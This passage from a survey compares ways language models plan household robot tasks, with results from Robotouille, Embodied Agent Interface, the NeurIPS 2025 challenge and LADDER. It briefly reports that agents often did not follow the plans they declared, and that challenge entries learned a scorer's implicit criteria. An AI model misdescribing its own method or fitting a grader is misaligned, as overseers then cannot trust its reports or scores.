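*Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a cooking simulator to test how models handle waiting. In one set of 100 problems, any food that needs cooking is already cooked. In the other, the robot has to fry, boil or fill things and can do something else in the meantime. An attempt succeeds if the robot finishes within 1.5 times the smallest possible number of steps.

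GPT-4o, which wrote some reasoning and one action at a time, succeeded on 47% of the problems without delays and 11% of those with delays. More than half of its successes without delays used the fewest possible steps, but only one of the 11 successes with delays did.

Poor timing explains only part of this drop. The problems with delays also tended to be longer and to use more equipment. In 53% of the failures, the main cause was that the model violated a precondition by trying to use a stove, sink or other station that already held something. When the model started the unattended steps first, it succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 6% when it didn't. This difference is expected, but with 11 successes in total it could be chance.

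Newer models do better. Li, Yan and Mortazavi (2026), in *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*, ran the same problems with a looser limit of three times the smallest number of steps:

| Model and method | Without delays | With delays |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, one step at a time | 53% | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B, one step at a time | 74% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one step at a time | 92% | 60% |
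| DeepSeek-R1 with GiG | 88% | 86% |

Their own system, GiG, keeps a graph of the states the robot has visited and warns the model when the robot keeps returning to the same ones. It also shows the model what each possible next action would do, and one action from a similar situation in an earlier successful run. With this help, DeepSeek-R1 did almost as well with delays as without them. The help is generous, though, because the predicted results come from the simulator's own rules and the earlier runs covered the same ten types of task. A robot can also take up to three times the smallest number of steps and still succeed, so these figures are a poor measure of speed.

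### Order combined with other conditions

A simple instruction about order seems to be easy for a strong model to follow. In *One Word, Different Action*, Liu, Yang and Lei (2026) recorded 85 situations with a real robot, 64 of which involved choosing a sequence of actions. They gave language models a text version of each situation, an instruction and a list of possible actions to choose from. The best model, GLM-5, was right 99.4% of the time when the instruction contained a single condition. That average covers order and three other kinds of condition, and Liu and colleagues give no separate score for order.

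They also found that models were better at keeping a decision when only the wording changed than at changing it when the meaning changed. GLM-5 scored 96% on the first and 84% on the second. Those scores almost certainly come from instructions that combined several conditions, because a model that was right 99.4% of the time on single conditions couldn't have failed 16% of single-condition pairs. None of the combined instructions involved order, so the finding doesn't show how models respond when "before" becomes "after".

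Tests of scheduling outside robotics suggest that models struggle when different kinds of constraints are combined. In *R-ConstraintBench*, Jain and Wetter (2025) gave models scheduling problems with more and more constraints, using the relocation of a data centre as an example. Strong models almost always found a valid schedule when there were only precedence constraints, but their success rate collapsed when the problems combined downtime, time windows and tasks that couldn't overlap.

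A small version of this can arise in the kitchen. Suppose the sink is out of use until minute 4, and the robot has to serve the salmon the moment it is hot. If the robot loads the microwave immediately, the salmon is ready at minute 6, when the robot would be in the middle of washing the mug. It therefore has to leave the mug until after serving, and it finishes at minute 12. If the robot waits a minute before loading, the salmon is ready at minute 7, just as it finishes the mug, and everything is done by minute 10. A rule like "start the microwave as early as possible" works well in the original problem but fails here.

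*SCHEDBench* (Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,132 scheduling problems, including factory jobs, nurses' shifts and school timetables, and found that rewording a problem without changing its content also lowered the share of valid schedules. A program that receives the constraints in a fixed format doesn't have this weakness, but a language model could still make the same mistake when translating the request into that format.

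### Errors in the list, the constraints and the durations

Reordering a list of tasks cannot fix a plan if a necessary task is missing. *Hybrid LLM-based Intelligent Framework for Robot Task Scheduling* (2026) gives an example in which a model's draft schedule for building a wall would have drained the robot's battery. A separate supervisor made the schedule workable by adding charging steps, which took one or two more units of time. A planner that could only reorder the original tasks could not have added those steps.

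One wrong constraint can also spoil a schedule, and the result depends on the kind of mistake:

- If the model leaves out "wash before wipe", the program may choose the order load, wipe, wash, serve. It also takes 8 minutes on paper, but the robot can't wipe the table while the mug is on it.
- If the model adds "serve before wash", perhaps because people usually eat before they do the dishes, a single order remains and it takes 12 minutes.
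- If the model adds both "serve before wash" and "wipe before load", the constraints form a loop and no order satisfies them.

The loop is the least harmful of these errors, because a program can detect it before the robot moves. The missing constraint shows up when the robot tries to wipe the table. The unnecessary constraint may never be noticed, because the robot still completes every task but takes longer than necessary.

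Durations are often guesses. GPT-3.5 estimated many of those in AsyncHow, and Lin and colleagues point out that "finding a gym" could take five minutes or a week. Bad estimates would do little damage in the kitchen example. With one appliance, starting it first and serving last is always best, whatever the durations, because the makespan then equals the larger of the two limits given earlier. To find this order, the planner needs only the information that the microwave runs by itself.

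With two appliances, the durations start to matter. Suppose the robot has to load an oven that runs for 20 minutes and a microwave that runs for 4, and loading each takes 2 minutes. Everything is hot after 22 minutes if the robot loads the oven first, and after 24 if it loads the microwave first. A planner that mixed up the two running times would choose the slower order.

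## Systems that combine the families, and tests that compare them

Many planners fit more than one of the four families because a plan can take several forms before the robot moves. Planners that are hard to classify help show which features matter in sorting them.

### Cases that fit more than one family

SayCan produces a sequence of steps, but its language model doesn't write it. A program picks each step by its score, so SayCan belongs with the planners that choose by value. Wang and colleagues describe its language model as a "semantic value function", although the model supplies only the probability of a phrase.

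A ProgPrompt program with no branches is a list of steps written in Python. `open(fridge)` followed by `pick(salmon)` is the same plan as its English equivalent. Calling it a program is useful only if the code does something a list can't, such as checking a condition or repeating an action.

TGPO uses reward to train a model that writes subgoals for a solver. It belongs with the planners that state a formal problem, because the grouping depends on what the model produces rather than how it learned. The model also chooses the order of the subgoals, which is part of writing a sequence.

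Vote-Tree-Planner is harder to assign to one family because it has features of the program, ordering and value families. GPT-3.5 writes plans in a code-like format and then rearranges their commands, and votes determine which command the robot carries out.

A reasoning model that calls robot tools, such as Gemini Robotics ER 2, writes each call in a format that looks like code. It is planning one step at a time if it waits for the result of `pick(mug)` before choosing the next call, but writing a program if it writes a loop that washes every mug. An agent's description of its own method is a poor guide to how it actually plans. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports that agents told to plan in a certain way often just reacted to their latest observation.

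A vision-language-action model may turn an instruction such as "heat the salmon" directly into movements. It still has to open the fridge before reaching for the fish, but it produces no written plan. Such a model falls outside all four families unless a higher-level model supplies the steps.

These cases are easier to sort by what the model outputs, what does the searching, and what checks the result than by family name. For example, LLM+P and a reasoning model could produce the same twelve kitchen steps. In LLM+P, the model writes a problem file and a solver searches for a plan, which is valid if the file is right. The reasoning model writes the steps itself and does any searching in its own text, and nothing checks the steps unless an engineer adds a checker. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* similarly covers how planners compare alternatives and how they express their decisions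 in separate parts.

The questions also apply to newer systems that mix the families. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a language model plans, and a formal model of what each action changes constrains every action the language model chooses. The output is a sequence, as in the first family, but the system checks the actions against the kind of rules a solver uses.

### The families side by side

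In this table, programs and formal problems have separate columns because they differ in where the search happens:

| | Sequence | Value | Program | Formal problem | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | Steps in words or function calls | Scores for possible steps | Code that calls skills | A goal, starting state or action rules | An order, or the constraints on it |
| What people supply | List of skills, usually an example | List of skills, plus feasibility estimates or a simulator | Functions for acting and sensing | Usually the action rules, and a solver | The tasks, and often their durations |
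| Where search happens | In the model's reasoning, if anywhere | In a program that compares options | While the model writes and tests the code, or when the code runs | In the solver | In the model or a scheduling program |
| What people can inspect before the robot moves | The whole plan, or only the next step | The next step and its score, or a whole plan if the program looks ahead | The code and its test results | The problem file and the plan | The order, constraints and timings |
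| Model calls per task | One, or one per step | At least one per step, and many more with tree search | One or more to write it, none to reuse it | One, plus any repairs | One, plus any repairs or votes |
| Typical failure | A missing step or violated precondition | A good next step that blocks a later one | A situation the code doesn't cover | A valid plan for the wrong problem | A missing constraint or an unnecessary wait |

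The last row gives one characteristic failure for each family, and most systems have others. *DUPLEX*, for example, lists invalid syntax as a weakness of LLM+P on complicated tasks. The number of calls is only a rough guide to cost, since one call with long reasoning can cost more than a dozen short ones.

### LoTa-Bench: an early common test

At first, most teams tested their planners in their own environments, often with human judges. *LoTa-Bench* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) introduced an automatic test built from two sets of household tasks. Its basic planner adds the most probable skill to the plan at each step, much like SayCan without the feasibility score.

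GPT-3 achieved the best result with this planner on ALFRED, completing 21% of the tasks. Choi and colleagues sorted its 162 failures by cause. About 60% came from choosing the wrong action or object, such as a pan instead of a pot. Another 22% came from ignoring the physical situation, for example by reaching for something in a closed drawer. In 12% of the failures, the instruction was ambiguous or wrong, so even a perfect planner might have failed.

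Training on ALFRED examples raised one LLaMA model's success rate from 14% to 60%. But on the other set of tasks, the share of subgoals that a planner trained this way completed fell from 32% to 10%. The training seems to have taught it skills specific to ALFRED more than a general ability to plan.

### Embodied Agent Interface: four jobs scored separately

A success rate doesn't show whether a model misunderstood the request or understood it and wrote a bad plan. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, therefore gave the same models four separate jobs:

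- Goal interpretation: turn a request into formal conditions, such as `hot(salmon)`.
- Subgoal decomposition: list intermediate conditions in order, such as the salmon being in the microwave and then being hot. A search program fills in the actions.
- Action sequencing: write every action.
- Transition modelling: write the preconditions and effects of each action in PDDL.

For each job, the model receives correct outputs from the other jobs. A model that writes actions, for example, starts from the correct formal goal, so a misread request can't lower its score. The test accepts different ways of reaching the same goal and sorts errors into types, such as missing steps and invented objects.

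In 2024, Li and colleagues tested 18 models on 338 instructions in VirtualHome and 100 in BEHAVIOR, a simulator whose tasks take more steps. These are the results for two of the strongest. F1 again combines accuracy with completeness:

| Job and measure | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, VirtualHome | o1-preview, VirtualHome | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BEHAVIOR | o1-preview, BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, F1 | 33% | 43% | 83% | 82% |
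| Subgoals, success | 89% | 89% | 39% | 60% |
| Actions, success | 76% | 65% | 60% | 81% |
| Action rules, F1 | 49% | 48% | 68% | 70% |
| Action rules, solver finds a plan | 81% | 72% | 82% | 89% |

Which model was better at writing actions depended on the simulator. Claude led by 11 percentage points in VirtualHome, and o1-preview led by 21 in BEHAVIOR. Writing subgoals was not reliably easier than writing actions, although subgoals are meant to simplify planning.

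Claude's low score for goals in VirtualHome came mostly from writing too many conditions. It found 70% of the correct conditions, but only 22% of the conditions it wrote were correct. Models often mistook intermediate states for final ones, for example by including an open freezer in the goal of getting a drink. In the kitchen example, adding `open(fridge)` to the goal would require the solver's plan to end with the fridge open.

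Everyday language caused other errors. In the meal-serving task, every model put the chicken on the table instead of on a plate, probably because people say "put the chicken on the table".

The last two rows measure the same rules in different ways and can give very different results. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rules in VirtualHome had an F1 score of only 34%, but a solver found plans with them 92% of the time. Leaving out a precondition makes a plan easier to find but less likely to work. Li and colleagues warn that the resulting plans may not be feasible in the actual environment.

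The four jobs cover parts of the sequence and formal-problem families, but the test includes no programs, scored steps or scheduling. The measures also differ between jobs, so an F1 score of 83% for goals and a success rate of 60% for actions don't show that goals are easier than actions.

### The 2025 challenge

The organisers turned the test into a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, with 58 teams and 4,745 hidden test instructions. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge*, compare the winning team, AxisTilted2, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no extra training or examples:

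| Job and measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro, VirtualHome | AxisTilted2, VirtualHome | Gemini 2.5 Pro, BEHAVIOR | AxisTilted2, BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, F1 | 38% | 65% | 85% | over 99% |
| Subgoals, success | 71% | 79% | 59% | 97% |
| Actions, success | 68% | 83% | 72% | 98% |
| Action rules, F1 | 45% | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| Action rules, solver finds a plan | 91% | over 99% | 96% | 99% |

AxisTilted2 used the official scoring program to build its training data. A large model such as GPT-5-mini wrote an answer, the scoring program listed the errors, and the model tried again up to eight times. The team then trained smaller models on the corrected answers. For BEHAVIOR, a model with 0.6 billion parameters was enough.

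Bao and colleagues conclude that planning doesn't need a huge model if the training data are good. Their result also suggests that much of the test consists of learning a simulator's conventions. They say the model succeeded partly because it learned the scoring program's implicit criteria, and that large models fail more because human habits differ from the simulator's conventions than because they lack general knowledge. One team found, for example, that the task "wash clothes" did not always require the clothes to end up clean.

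The second-placed team, SingaX, did not train any models. It had GPT-5 turn records of past errors into short rules, such as opening a closed container before using what is inside, and added these rules to the prompt. It then collected answers from three families of models and had another model choose the best.

CtrlAct, in third place, raised its success at writing actions from 79% to 85% by generating several candidates. The team also tried reinforcement learning, which made the order of its plans worse. Training with rewards improved TGPO and similar planners, and one team's attempt is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general.

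All the tasks came with a text description of the objects, and every valid action succeeded. The organisers limited the 2026 edition to VirtualHome, where the winning scores had left more room for improvement (Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents, *EAI Challenge @ CVPR 2026*, 2026). Researchers still use the original tasks. In *Generate-then-Rank*, Lei and Liang (2026) trained a model to choose among several formal goals it had written, because a mistake in the goal carries over into every later step.

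### Text, code and formal goals on the same tasks

The closest thing to a direct comparison of the families is *LADDER* (2026), a set of 145 simulated tasks that require between one and ten pick-and-place actions. It tests systems that plan in different forms:

| System | Plan | What carries it out | Check during the task | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | None | Learned policy | None | Nothing |
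| VoLo | Subgoals in text | Learned policy | Vision-language model | Replans |
| CaP-X | Python program | Motion functions | Vision-language model | Writes a new program |
| TiPToP | Goal conditions for a solver | Task and motion planner | None | Nothing |
| GPT-Policy | Next tool call | Motion functions | Vision-language model | Chooses another call |

The learned policy is a vision-language-action model. When given the full instruction, it succeeded 85% of the time with one object to place, 27% with two and never with five. Another version used the same kind of policy but gave it one text subgoal at a time, checked each result with a camera and retried failures. This version succeeded 80% of the time with one object, 58% with two and 8% with five.

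Dividing the task therefore helped, but not enough for long tasks. If each placement had an independent 80% chance of success, the robot would complete five placements about 33% of the time, but it did so only 8% of the time. One possible reason for the gap is that the robot sometimes undid a placement it had already completed.

GPT-Policy, which used GPT-6 Astra, scored about 62% overall, compared with roughly 25% for the systems that gave text subgoals to a learned policy. GPT-Policy also used different motion software and received exact depth images from the simulator, so the result doesn't show that tool calls are a better form of plan. The simulation paused while each system was computing, so slow planning did not lower a system's score.

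The weak point was often outside the plan. In a separate test, vision-language models divided instructions correctly up to 93% of the time but tracked the state of the scene correctly at most 71% of the time. *LADDER* attributes the limit on the text-subgoal systems mainly to the policy's physical errors.

*Agentic World Action Models* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the plan's form, in a narrower experiment that compares kinds of written guidance for a robot model. Programs with comments worked better than plain-language subgoals on seven of eight tasks. Removing the comments lowered performance on all eight, so the comments seem to matter as well as the code.

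For formal problems, the best method depends on how complicated the task is and whether the system can correct its PDDL files. In *PDDL-ART* (2026), writing steps directly worked well on easy tasks, but both this method and writing PDDL in one attempt did worse as tasks became harder. Only the version with two stages of correction kept a high success rate across the tasks. Similarly, in *PDDLCoder*, a model that reasoned and then wrote the plan did well overall but failed when a plan involved more than 100 objects, while the system that wrote and repaired PDDL solved the largest problem in the test.

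None of these tests shows that one method is best in general. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* compared four ways of organising a plan, including fixed sequences and search, and the best one varied with the environment and the model. Letting the model choose among them worked less well than using the best single method throughout.

### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

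Vote-Tree-Planner succeeded on 43% of its household tasks and SLINVIT on 97%. These figures don't show which planner is better, because they come from different simulators and SLINVIT could try actions in copies of the simulated house before choosing one.

Even a small difference in the robot's skills can change which plans work. In LoTa-Bench, the simulated robot can hold one object in ALFRED tasks and two in VirtualHome. A plan to pick up a plate while still holding a mug would fail in ALFRED but could work in VirtualHome. Choi and colleagues also gave the planner the location of every object, which a real robot would have to find with its cameras.

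The same name can refer to different systems. *Exploratory Retrieval-Augmented Planning For Continual Embodied Instruction Following* (2025) includes SayCan as a baseline, but its version gets feasibility estimates from a language model and the agent's experience, and by default uses a model with 8 billion parameters. The original SayCan used separately trained value functions and a far larger model, so a low score for the newer version does not show that the original failed.

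The prompt also affects results. When Choi and colleagues picked different random sets of 12 examples for the same model, its success rate ranged from 10% to 18%. In *RoboInspector* (2025), GPT-4 used the Code as Policies method to write code for rotating an object, and succeeded 64% of the time with one wording of the instruction and 92% with another. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports that a trained planner averaged 92.5% when it received problems in JSON, a structured data format, and 84% when it received them in plain language.

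The system that carries out a plan can affect success more than the plan does. *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) had two models carry out identical written plans in ALFWorld. With plans from one planner, Qwen3-8B succeeded 44% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 96%. Retraining the planner to write in a different format raised Qwen's rate to 62% but made almost no difference to Claude's.

Retries also make scores hard to compare. In Blocksworld, for example, repeated feedback greatly improved o1-preview's score. If a table compared one model's score on a single attempt with another's after several, the difference would partly reflect the number of attempts.

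Published results can conflict even for the same model on the same benchmark. *ReCAPA* (2026) reports leading scores on BEHAVIOR of 77% for writing actions and 53% for subgoals, ahead of o1-preview. But Li and colleagues had measured o1-preview at 81% and 60%, so the two accounts can't both be right unless the test conditions differed.

A fair test keeps most conditions the same. *CodeActionBench* (2026) gives nine code-writing agents the same robot functions, budgets and set of 25 tasks. A hidden program checks the physical result, and the agents never see its verdict, so they can't use it to revise their work.

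To compare the families, researchers would also need the same model to write steps, programs and problem files for the same tasks. They would have to give every version the same information, which is hard because a solver needs the preconditions and effects of every skill, while a planner that writes steps often receives only the skills' names. If only the solver's version is given the rule that the robot needs an empty hand to open the microwave, its lead may come from that rule rather than from the search.
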